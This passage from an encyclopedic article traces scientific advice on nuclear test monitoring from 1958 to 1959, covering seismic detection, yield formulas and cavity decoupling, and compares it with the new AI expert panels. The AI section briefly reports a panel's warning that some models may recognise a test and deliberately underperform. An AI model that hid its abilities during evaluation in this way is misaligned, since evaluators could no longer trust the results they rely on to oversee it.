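# Scientific advisory bodies in arms control and AI risk governance

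## Kinds of scientific advisory body and the questions they are asked

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts who tell governments what the evidence supports on a technical question but have no power to decide policy. The experts may give this advice at a government's request or on their own initiative. In arms control, such groups have studied whether seismographs can distinguish small nuclear explosions from earthquakes, whether chemists have found ways to evade a list of banned substances, and what inspectors would need to see during a visit. Since 2023, governments have also commissioned expert panels on artificial intelligence (AI), largely to learn what the most capable systems can do and how they might cause harm.

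Scientific advice on arms control took much of its modern shape in the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Western officials feared that a closed society could test in secret, while the Soviet government held that inspections without a prior treaty commitment would help American spies. These political worries depended partly on what instruments could detect from a distance, which physicists and seismologists could try to find out.

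### Five kinds of body

The bodies in this history differ most in who appoints the members and who receives the advice.

Some experts advise a single government from inside it. President Dwight Eisenhower founded the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. According to the Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975), it had eighteen members and no operating responsibilities, and about half of its panels' studies dealt with national security. Such advisers can see secret material and speak frankly to the president. A rival government will give their findings little weight, because it cannot see the data and has reason to suspect their motives.

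Rival governments can instead send expert delegations to work out a joint text. At the Conference of Experts in Geneva in July and August 1958, a Western team and delegations from the Soviet Union and three of its allies worked on a joint text about how to detect nuclear tests. Because delegates speak for their governments, their signatures carry some weight at home, but politics can also delay agreement on technical points. Scoville recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet side held up one set of conclusions for several weeks, apparently until instructions came from Moscow. States also name the members of the United Nations' groups of governmental experts, who usually speak for their governments too.

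Some treaties have their own standing scientific board. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the 1993 ban on those weapons, has a Scientific Advisory Board. States nominate candidates, and the organisation's Director-General appoints members from among them and receives their advice. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) also cite panels under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants. Such boards are usually asked whether new science has opened a gap in the treaty's rules, and never whether the treaty was a good idea.

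Governments do not appoint the members of unofficial networks, which offer their advice to anyone willing to listen. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in Nova Scotia in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War who did not speak for their governments. Diplomats call such contact "track two". The Royal Society's *Scientific cooperation to support nuclear arms control and disarmament* (2010) argues that scientists are well placed to prepare the ground for later negotiations because they often already work across borders on shared problems.

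International assessment panels review research for many governments. The UN General Assembly set up an early panel on the effects of atomic radiation in 1955. Velasco and colleagues attribute its lasting authority to a division of labour in which the committee evaluates the science and other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, write the safety standards. The newest panel is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, according to CADE, a civil society project on digital governance. The *International AI Safety Report*, a separate series, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

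Panels of this kind vary a good deal in how much influence they give governments over the text. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity, and no government approves their wording. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) took comments on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* from the nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations but kept full discretion over what they wrote.

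People also move between the kinds of advisory body. James Fisk sat on Eisenhower's committee and led the American delegation to Geneva in 1958, according to a record of the committee's work in an archive run by the human rights group ICAAD. The committee advised on whether a test ban would suit the United States and concluded that it would, but in Geneva Fisk needed conclusions that Soviet experts would also sign.

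### From a finding to a treaty clause

A technical statement goes through roughly six steps on its way into a treaty: a question, evidence, a finding, a judgement of adequacy, negotiation and ratification. The steps do not always happen in this order, because negotiators often send a question back to the experts halfway through.

Governments usually set the question, and its wording affects whether experts can answer it. Experts can work out whether a network of stations can detect underground tests of a given size, but not whether a government should stop testing, because that depends on what the government wants and what it is prepared to risk. According to Scoville, the 1958 conference lost its first two days to this problem, as Soviet delegates wanted advance agreement that testing would end if the conference succeeded and Western delegates insisted on a purely technical agenda.

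Experts are most reliable when they gather evidence and turn it into a finding. A finding is most useful to a negotiator when it includes a threshold and a level of confidence. For example, the US National Academies estimate that the seismic stations in the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can detect explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world with 90 per cent confidence, provided that the surrounding rock takes up the full force of the blast. The treaty is the 1996 agreement to ban all nuclear explosions. Seismologists in another country can test such an estimate against their own records.

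Once experts have estimated what a monitoring network can detect, someone has to decide whether that is good enough. A network that detects nine in ten explosions of a given size will miss a larger share of smaller ones. The decision depends on whether a government would gain much from an undetected test, whether it would run a nine-in-ten risk of exposure to attempt one, and how the danger of undetected tests compares with the benefit of ending everyone else's tests. Experts can quantify parts of this, but weighing them is a political judgment. Richards and Zavales find that test ban debates have blurred the line between technical and political judgments since 1958, as reviews of what instruments can do turn into rulings on whether the capability is acceptable. Better instruments cannot remove the need for such a ruling because, as the Royal Society points out, verification can never be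 perfect.

Negotiators trade stations, visits and vetoes against their other demands, so the figures in the final text may not match any expert's estimate. In 1959, Soviet negotiators openly insisted that political considerations should determine the number of on-site inspections, while the Western side wanted technical criteria to trigger each inspection automatically.

After a state's diplomats sign a treaty, its own institutions decide whether to ratify it, and they consider the technical questions again. Legislators hear expert testimony at this stage and decide which experts to believe. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent more than two years studying how well the United States could monitor two treaties that limited nuclear tests, to help the full Senate judge them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019) attributes the US decision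 in 1999 not to ratify the comprehensive ban partly to fear that small or concealed tests might escape detection.

Expert authority has had similar limits outside arms control. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and proposed safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Their proposals formed the core of federal guidelines the next year. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, then held months of public meetings and adopted rules that went further than the federal ones.

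The AI panels are designed to report findings without recommending specific policies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations.

### Terms from the monitoring of nuclear tests

Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that parties need verification to be confident that giving up a weapon will leave them more secure. The evidence of a nuclear test is physical. An explosion can produce radioactive material, a flash of light, radio signals, and waves through air, water and rock. When the explosion is deep underground, the waves through rock are usually the first sign and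 sometimes the only one.

*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides seismic work into detection, identification and the estimation of yield. Detection means noticing that an event occurred. Several stations record a wave, and analysts pick out the records that belong together and calculate where the wave began. The sorting takes some care because there are many earthquakes. Richards and Zavales count about ten a day with waves comparable in size to those of a 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957.

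Identification means determining what kind of event caused a signal. One early method used the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so every distant station should first record an upward movement. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so at least some stations should record a downward first movement. Background noise can easily hide that movement in a weak signal. In 1958, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* informed the US National Security Council that the existing American system would detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more with 90 to 100 per cent certainty, but could not identify them as nuclear.

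Yield is the energy of an explosion, in kilotons (kt); one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. Seismographs do not measure yield directly. They record ground motion, from which seismologists calculate a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so that one unit more means ten times the motion. To get from a magnitude *m* to a yield *Y*, seismologists need a formula that they have fitted to explosions of known size, and the formula changes with the place. Richards and Zavales give these two, with logarithms to base 10:

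- Nevada Test Site, United States: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Balapan area of the Semipalatinsk Test Site, Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

At magnitude 4.75, the Nevada formula gives a yield of about 10 kt and the Kazakhstan formula gives 2.5 kt. A 10 kt explosion at the Soviet site should register a magnitude of 5.2. An analyst who mistakenly used the Nevada formula for that explosion would get about 38 kt, nearly four times the true yield, which could make a government that had kept to a limit appear to have broken it.

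In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit the place where a suspicious event occurred. A deep underground explosion may leave little to see on the surface. Scoville describes a team searching for recently used mine shafts, excavations and instruments, and perhaps drilling many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample that would prove the violation.

### Terms from AI

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code and analysing images. The most capable general-purpose systems are called frontier AI. Narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, leaves self-driving cars out of its scope because they are narrow AI.

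Model evaluation is the systematic testing of what an AI system can do, where it is vulnerable and what effects it might have, before or after its release. The simplest tool is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that yields a score. In "red-teaming", testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. In an uplift study, researchers estimate how much an AI system helps people with a task by comparing those who use it with those who have, for example, only an internet connection.

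Evaluations are the closest thing the AI panels have to a seismic record, but the comparison is loose, partly because AI capability has no unit like the kiloton. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The UN panel reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning at doctoral level, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent in 2026, and a test that nearly all the leading models pass cannot show which of them is stronger. A model may also have memorised published answers during training. Seismologists have had to consider that a government might muffle an explosion, whereas the panel warns that some AI models may themselves be able to recognise a test and perform below their real ability.

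### Dates

The AI panels are still at an early stage. Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, and its next annual report is to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

| Date | Event |
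|---|---|
| 1957 | Scientists from East and West hold the first Pugwash conference (July); Eisenhower founds the President's Science Advisory Committee (November) |
| July–August 1958 | The Conference of Experts meets in Geneva |
| 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground |
| 1972 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limits missile defences |
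| 1976 | The Group of Scientific Experts begins work in Geneva on the exchange of seismic data |
| 1986 | American and Soviet scientists set up seismographs near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan |
| 1996 | States agree on the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty; the US Senate declines to ratify it three years later |
| 1997 | The Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for a Scientific Advisory Board, enters into force |
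| 2017 | A UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons holds its first meeting |
| November 2023 | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commission a scientific report on advanced AI |
| January 2025 | The first full *International AI Safety Report* appears |
| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| February–March 2026 | The second *International AI Safety Report* appears; the UN panel meets for the first time |
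| July 2026 | The UN panel publishes its preliminary report, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva |

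## Checkable technical claims: the dispute over detecting nuclear tests, 1958–1959

A technical claim is checkable when a rival government's experts can test it with their own data and instruments. In monitoring, such a claim needs a quantity, such as the yield of an explosion; a threshold, the smallest value for which the claim is meant to hold; and a confidence level, the share of cases in which it should turn out right. It must also specify the instrument, because two seismographs can record the same event differently, and include an assumption about cheating, because a bomb set off in solid rock is easier to detect than one a government has tried to hide. The statement "seismographs can police a test ban" lacks all five parts, so no measurement could refute it.

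Some scientists hoped that checkable technical claims would produce agreement. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, quotes Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who expected scientists of all countries to reach a common solution once an international problem was stated in scientific terms. He wrote this in October 1958, just after the Geneva experts had signed their joint report, when they had very little data. A year later the experts could not agree, even though they had more data and more exact claims.

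### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts ran from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Drawing on the verbatim records and interviews with many participants, Jacobson and Stein (1966) find in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that the US State Department sent only junior advisers and did not tell its scientists what position to take or what would happen to their report. Fisk, the chairman, was neutral on a test ban. Of his two fellow delegates, Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban and Robert Bacher moderately supported one. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, as a full member.

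Having many measurements made agreement easier. Soviet scientists had calculated from theory how far away instruments could detect the pressure wave from an explosion in the air. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the practical ranges were much shorter. According to Scoville, the Soviet delegation argued for a while and then accepted the Western draft with minor changes.

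Fedorov also made a claim that the Americans could check against their own records. He told the conference that the Soviet Union had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer, and he gave the time of each. Washington had announced only 14. The Americans had attempted 32, but only 30 had gone off. According to Jacobson and Stein, the Western scientists concluded that the list must have come from some method other than those under discussion. Soviet ships may have been listening to American communications.

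The experts had data from only one deep underground explosion, Rainier, a 1.7 kt American test in Nevada on 19 September 1957. They had to extrapolate from it to all other yields and kinds of rock. They relied on the direction of the first ground movement to tell explosions from earthquakes, and agreed that at least five well-placed stations should record this movement clearly. The Western experts would not rely on stations run entirely by the country under suspicion, because a technician could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires.

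The number of control posts depended on how the experts applied this rule and to what yield. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts, apparently spaced to detect sound waves in the air, which instruments can pick up from further away. Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, applied the five-station rule to explosions of 1 kt and arrived at about 650 posts. On 5 August William Penney, the head of the British delegation, presented a Western compromise with a higher threshold, which became the basis of the agreed system.

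| Proposal | Control posts | Estimated ability to identify underground events |
|---|---|---|
| Fedorov | 100–110 | 5% at 1 kt, 50% at 5 kt, 90% at 20 kt (a Western estimate) |
| Brown and Latter | about 650 | 90% at 1 kt |
| Penney, as agreed | 160–170 on land, about 10 ships | 90% at 5 kt, a small percentage at 1 kt |

The 90 per cent figure for the agreed system is the share of earthquakes as strong as a 5 kt explosion that the network would recognise as natural. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes of that strength would remain under suspicion each year, and a real explosion would have to be found among them. Scoville points out that without a visit to the site, a government could always say that its deep underground explosion had been an earthquake.

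The Geneva claim included a quantity, a threshold and a confidence level, and the experts also specified the equipment for each post. The evidence was much weaker than this precision suggests. The experts declined to recommend a system for detecting high-altitude explosions, for which they had no measurements, but they recommended a worldwide system for underground explosions, for which they had only one.

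They paid little attention to cheating. Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University who had just chaired a US government study of a test ban, presented a paper arguing that nobody could muffle an underground explosion. He had already written an appendix with Brown on concealing underground tests for that study's report, which is in the archive run by ICAAD. Other American scientists warned of ways to disguise a test, but the joint report mentioned their points only in passing.

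### New data from Nevada

In September and October 1958 the United States conducted the Hardtack II test series in Nevada. Two of the underground explosions, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (about 20 kt), gave seismologists enough data to check the Geneva figures.

The seismologists concluded that they had overestimated the magnitude of Rainier. The seven stations that had recorded Rainier gave higher readings for Logan and Blanca than the average of all seventeen stations now available, so their readings had probably been too high in 1957 as well. Three other stations at similar distances had not recorded Rainier, and the seismologists had left them out of the calculation. They lowered the estimate from 4.25 to 4.06. Since weak earthquakes are more common than strong ones, this meant that more earthquakes resembled a Rainier-sized explosion. The first ground movement was also weaker than expected.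 The seismologists decided that it had to be three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice, for its direction to be reliable.

American negotiators presented these results in Geneva on 5 January 1959. They estimated that 200 to 1,000 earthquakes a year equivalent to 5 kt or more would go unidentified, at least ten times the earlier figure. Later that month Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, gave the Senate an estimate of 700 to 3,000. According to Richards and Zavales, the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the system would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kt, not at the 5 kt the experts had promised.

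These revisions were also uncertain. The change in Rainier's magnitude was 0.19, less than half the stated margin of error of 0.4, and the scientists who first briefed the negotiators thought the new results fell within experimental error. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who took part in the later talks, told Congress in 1960 that seismologists had good counts of small earthquakes only for California and New Zealand. He thought the uncertainty in applying those counts to the rest of the world was considerably larger than the whole change caused by Hardtack II.

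### Technical Working Group 2

For most of 1959, Soviet diplomats refused to discuss the new data. They agreed to in November, and American, Soviet and British scientists met in Geneva as Technical Working Group 2 from 25 November to 18 December. Fisk, Fedorov and Penney again led the delegations. Fedorov wanted to keep the 1958 report as the basis for a treaty, while Fisk wanted to recalculate what the network could do.

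The American readings came from a seismograph designed by Hugo Benioff of the California Institute of Technology. Soviet delegates objected that this was not the instrument specified in 1958 and that it distorted the signal. Fisk answered that no existing seismograph met the specification, including Soviet ones. In the second week the delegates discovered that the Russian and English texts of the specification differed, and that each side had thought the specification described instruments like its own.

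The Americans then built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the text. On 9 December they installed it in Oklahoma next to an instrument similar to those used in Nevada. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the new seismograph was considerably worse at showing the first movement. The Soviet delegation still held that the Nevada data were irrelevant because they came from the wrong instrument. This was a fair objection to extrapolating from the data, but the Oklahoma result made it awkward to press. If the specified instrument was worse than the Benioff seismographs used in Nevada, the Geneva network would identify fewer events than the Nevada data implied.

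The delegations also disagreed about which readings to count. A layer deep in the Earth's upper mantle slows seismic waves and spreads them out, so stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km from an explosion record weak signals or none. Seismologists called this range of distances the shadow zone. The Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko left out all readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 km, as well as the far lower readings from two California stations. He calculated a magnitude of 5.1 for Blanca, while the Americans, who kept all the readings, got 4.8.

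Romney saw no seismological justification for the exclusions, and John Tukey, a mathematician in the American delegation, accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers. Riznichenko was right that the shadow zone weakens signals, but he was discarding low readings because they were low, and the result suited his government. Also, because the magnitude was meant to compare explosions with earthquakes, a seismologist who drops shadow-zone readings for explosions would have to drop them for earthquakes too.

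### How two formulas gave 25,000 earthquakes or 3,000

The choice of readings affected the formula that links magnitude to yield. The Soviet seismologists also excluded the data from the smaller explosions and recalculated some of the other magnitudes. Barth gives the two results for magnitude *M* and yield *Y*:

- United States: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet Union: *M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log *Y*

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a 1 kt explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 in the American formula and 4.2 in the Soviet one. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1 kt explosion. The Americans now raised this figure to 25,000. The Soviet delegation lowered it to 7,400 and then, in its final report, to 3,000.

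The formulas alone could explain much of this difference. A rough calculation illustrates this, though it does not reconstruct either delegation's method. Suppose that earthquakes become ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. The formulas differ by 0.55 at 1 kt, so about 3.5 times as many earthquakes (10 to the power of 0.55) should exceed the American magnitude as exceed the Soviet one. Dividing 25,000 by 3.5 gives about 7,000, which is close to the first Soviet figure.

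The tenfold assumption is reasonable but not exact. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962), American and British experts expected to detect about 125 shallow events a year in the Soviet Union down to magnitude 4.75, and about 1,000 down to magnitude 3.75. Using this factor of eight instead of ten would raise the 7,000 to about 8,000. It would not explain the final Soviet figure of 3,000, which, with the tenfold assumption, would require the formulas to differ by about 0.9.

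The same calculation for larger explosions gives a much smaller disagreement:

| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Ratio of earthquake counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.5 |
| 5 kt | 4.35 | 4.67 | 2.1 |
| 20 kt | 4.95 | 5.07 | 1.3 |

The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kt, so the scientists nearly agreed about explosions the size of Blanca. They disagreed most about small explosions, where the signals were weakest and the Soviet side had discarded the data.

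Seismologists' later formula for the Nevada test site gives a 1 kt explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two sides' figures. Their formula for Kazakhstan gives 4.45, so an explosion at the Soviet site would have been easier to detect than even the Soviet delegation maintained. Romney had expected at least 100 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could distinguish from a 5 kt explosion, but Richards and Zavales put the actual number at approximately zero. The Soviet scientists were closer to the truth about how well a network could monitor their country, though they could not have proved it with the data they had in 1959.

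### The large cavity

Most of the American scientists were more worried about cheating than about the Hardtack II data. After the 1958 conference, the physicist Edward Teller, a determined opponent of a test ban, had asked scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to look for ways a violator could evade the Geneva network. They considered setting off a bomb inside a mountain, in a porous container, or in a container that would expand. None of this seemed very practical. Then Albert Latter of RAND reconsidered setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, an idea Bethe had dismissed in Geneva.

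When a bomb explodes in a tight hole, it permanently deforms the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is so low that the rock gives a little and springs back. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, which lowers the magnitude by about 2.5. Barth notes that an explosion with 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb could then escape the monitoring system. Specialists call the technique decoupling because the cavity partly disconnects the explosion from the rock.

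Bethe accepted the theory and joined Latter in presenting it to Technical Working Group 2, where he had to tell the Soviet scientists that his earlier calculations were "not correct". He later wrote that he had been "deeply embarrassed", because the argument implied that the Soviet Union would cheat on a massive scale. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would have essentially no effect on the signal, and another said it might even strengthen the signal. Jacobson and Stein report that the Soviet delegation eventually conceded the theory but saw no proof that it would work in practice, while Barth writes that the delegation kept rejecting it as speculation.

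Neither side had much practical evidence. The British had set off small charges of TNT in cavities, and the results supported Latter. American experiments with chemical explosives, which began the day before the group adjourned, also supported the theory but indicated a factor below 300. An American panel of specialists thought that a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more realistic. Digging the cavity was also difficult. In 1962 the United States planned one for a nuclear explosion of only 100 tons, and the work was supposed to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, even though it was not trying to keep the work secret.

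### Why the scientists divided by country

The scientists could agree only on a short procedural report with four annexes. One annex contained joint recommendations for better instruments and techniques. In the other three, the American, Soviet and British delegations each set out their own views. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, which records Fisk's briefing of senior officials afterwards, calls the result "a largely disagreed report".

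Precise claims had still allowed the scientists to catch some errors. On 3 December, for instance, the Soviet delegation proposed criteria for deciding which events inspectors could investigate. The Americans applied them to Logan and Blanca and argued that both explosions would have passed as earthquakes. The Soviet scientists left the criteria out of their final statement. The American criteria had the opposite fault, since they would have left most earthquakes open to suspicion. The Americans admitted this but replied that nobody yet knew enough to do better.

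On the main questions, precise claims mostly helped the scientists see where they disagreed. Anyone could now trace the gap between the estimates of 25,000 and 3,000 earthquakes to particular stations and explosions, but no formula could determine which readings to trust. Agreement may even have been easier in 1958 because the scientists had so little evidence to argue about. With only the Rainier test to go on, neither side could prove the other wrong, and they could compromise.

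Accounts differ on why the scientists lined up by country. The political commentator Robert Gilpin, writing in 1962, blamed the Soviet delegation for making specious arguments. The delegation does seem to have had firm instructions. Jacobson and Stein infer from its behaviour that it could not accept any statement that the Geneva network was less effective than the experts had estimated. But Barth finds no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists made arguments they did not believe or at least consider scientifically defensible.

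The American scientists had no orders to disagree, but they were not neutral. Their government insisted on international controls and so had to show that controls were necessary. The scientists also distrusted the Soviet Union, and Fisk said that they had tried to be as careful and conservative as they could. Being conservative here meant assuming that detection was difficult. Because they had data from so few explosions, scientists on both sides could follow their government's preference without saying anything they knew to be false.

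Bethe wanted a test ban, yet he argued for the cavity theory, one of the strongest technical arguments against one. Latter, who opposed a ban, made the same case alongside him. Bethe's example is the best evidence that people were not simply defending the policy they liked. However, it still fits the national pattern, since he was an American defending the American position. The British came closer to being an exception. In their annex, they agreed with the Americans on most points but not on the magnitudes or the number of equivalent earthquakes, the issue on which the two formulas differed.

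Distrust still kept even correct claims from being accepted. In March 1960 Soviet scientists set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a 5 kt nuclear explosion under the conditions of Rainier. This was an early hint that the same yield produces stronger signals in some places than in others. Albert Latter rejected the report because it came without confirming details. Richards and Zavales would now expect both explosions to register a magnitude of about 4.5, as the Soviet scientists had reported.

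## Why experts could not settle how much verification is enough

Experts can calculate how likely inspectors are to catch a violation, but they cannot decide for a government whether verification is adequate, or good enough for a treaty's purpose. Suppose that inspectors visit a random 30 per cent of unidentified seismic events and recognise a nuclear test whenever they visit one. They would have a 30 per cent chance of catching a government that tested once, and an 83 per cent chance of catching one that tested five times (1 − 0.7⁵). No further measurement can determine whether an 83 per cent risk of being caught would deter Soviet leaders, or whether the United States could accept a 17 per cent chance of missing all five tests.

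President Eisenhower's advisers told him much the same. In the spring of 1959, James Killian, his special assistant for science and technology, warned in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* that a monitoring system might at most make cheating costly and uncertain. He thought the technical factors were probably less important than the political aims. The following year, Secretary of State Christian Herter passed on a presentation by the president's science advisers in *Letter From Herter to McCone*. They expected research to lower the yield below which an explosion could pass for an earthquake, but never to zero. Whether to accept possible cheating below that yield would be "a purely political decision".

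In practice the advisers found it hard to keep the two questions apart.

### The Bethe Panel

In January 1958 the National Security Council asked for a study of how well the United States could monitor a test ban and what each side would lose by ending its tests. Hans Bethe chaired the panel. Its members came mostly from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces and the agencies that ran the nuclear programme. According to Jacobson and Stein, none of them was a seismologist, and the State Department sent only a junior officer as an observer.

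Richards and Zavales criticise the panel for judging the political effects of a ban without any diplomats or political scientists. They say the panel found that a ban carried small risks for the United States and offered large political advantages. The panel's report to the National Security Council, now partly declassified, is more cautious. The members compared American and Soviet warheads in detail but could not agree whether a ban would be a net military advantage, and they said they had not had time to assess the military effects.

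The verdict in favour of a ban came two weeks later from a different group, the President's Science Advisory Committee. The Bethe report had gone to the Council without recommendations, and the committee met in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April 1958 to discuss what followed from it (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959). It concluded that a ban would preserve American superiority for at least several years, and that an early agreement was greatly to the country's "technical advantage". Although the committee called the advantage technical, it was giving policy advice.

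The Bethe Panel did make one judgement about adequacy, calling a system of about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, with mobile inspection teams and occasional overflights, "adequate for safeguarding" a test ban. The members expected some 2,500 earth disturbances a year above a size that is still classified. With 45 well-placed seismic stations, analysts could identify about 88 per cent of these as earthquakes, leaving about 300 unexplained. Above a larger size, also classified, the number of unexplained disturbances fell to about 35. The panel could not determine from seismology whether either number was low enough.

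The panel's CIA member, Herbert Scoville, thought that far fewer stations would be enough. They might miss a very small underground test, but he believed that, combined with on-site inspections, they would deter the Soviet Union from any significant series of tests. He had the same seismic estimates as his colleagues, but they had designed a system with a high chance of catching every test above a given size, while he wanted one that made cheating too risky to be worthwhile. The others conceded that enforcement might not need such a high chance of detection, since the risk of being caught would grow quickly for a country that needed several tests.

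### Romney's estimate and the Berkner Panel

In January 1959, Carl Romney told the Senate that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5 kt explosions (Jacobson and Stein give the upper figure as 600). The true number was about zero. A senator who heard Romney's estimate could reasonably have concluded that a test ban was hopeless, because no government would admit foreign inspectors hundreds of times a year.

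Richards and Zavales trace the mistake to several estimates, all of which made monitoring look harder than it was:

| Quantity | Romney's estimate | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or more | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Lowest magnitude that a dense network detects reliably | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of an explosion of magnitude 4.75 | 19 kt | 10 kt in Nevada, 2.5 kt in Kazakhstan |

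The effects of these errors multiplied. Romney was apparently using the formula *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*, which gives a 5 kt explosion a magnitude of 4.37. The later formula for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan gives 4.97. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, that difference alone cuts the number that could be confused with the explosion by about three quarters. Correcting the worldwide count cuts the remainder by more than half. By this rough estimate, Romney's figure of 100 to 500 falls to between 10 and 45.

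Seismologists eliminated most of the remainder with a method that was not available in 1959. They had been relying on the fastest waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, but in the early 1960s they found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do. In 1963 a group compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and reported that most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions of similar size. Seismologists later showed that they could identify 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes from their depth or their location under the sea, and the other 10 per cent by comparing the two kinds of wave.

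Romney could not have known this, but the true value lay far outside the range he gave senators. Anyone deciding whether monitoring was adequate would have needed to know how little evidence supported that range.

Meanwhile, at the State Department's request, Killian had asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to find out whether better equipment could restore the capability promised in Geneva. In March 1959 the Berkner Panel proposed putting 100 seismometers at each station instead of 10. It also proposed unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions, which it expected to identify 98 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kt. In theory, the proposed network was far better than the Geneva network.

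It did little to help the negotiations. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, objected that waiting for these improvements would delay a ban for years, and that the people who installed and serviced the unmanned stations could spy. The panel had also studied concealment, and the president's advisory committee noted that hiding a large test would be very expensive. The committee did not try to work out how much that expense should count when judging a treaty.

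The Berkner Panel had more influence on science. Before 1960, seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. The panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government provided it. Part of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismographs, whose records helped correct the 1959 estimates.

### What governments accepted in practice

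Tests in outer space offered another way to cheat, and American scientists disagreed about how much it mattered. Wolfgang Panofsky, who had chaired a study of the subject, told Congress that a determined violator could probably always find an undetectable method, but he questioned whether anyone would have enough reason to go to that much trouble. Byron Leonard of the Space Technology Laboratory thought it would be "no trick at all" to test beyond the range of the detectors. Edward Teller said the loophole was big enough for a herd of wild elephants. All three were using the same technical data, as Jacobson and Stein point out, but they differed over how much security the United States needed.

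The government was also inconsistent. It considered the gap in detecting tests in space a serious obstacle to a treaty, yet few officials were willing to pay for the full detection system. In 1963 the United States agreed to ban tests in space anyway, before basic parts of its own system for detecting them were working.

The United States had accepted, for nearly three years, a halt to testing that it could not verify. As far as anyone could establish, none of the three nuclear powers tested between November 1958 and the end of August 1961. The Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, which advised the Kennedy administration on whether to resume, did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret during that time. American leaders had decided that breaking off the halt would do them more harm than the risk of being cheated, but they were not willing to accept the same risk in a treaty.

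### Bargaining over inspections

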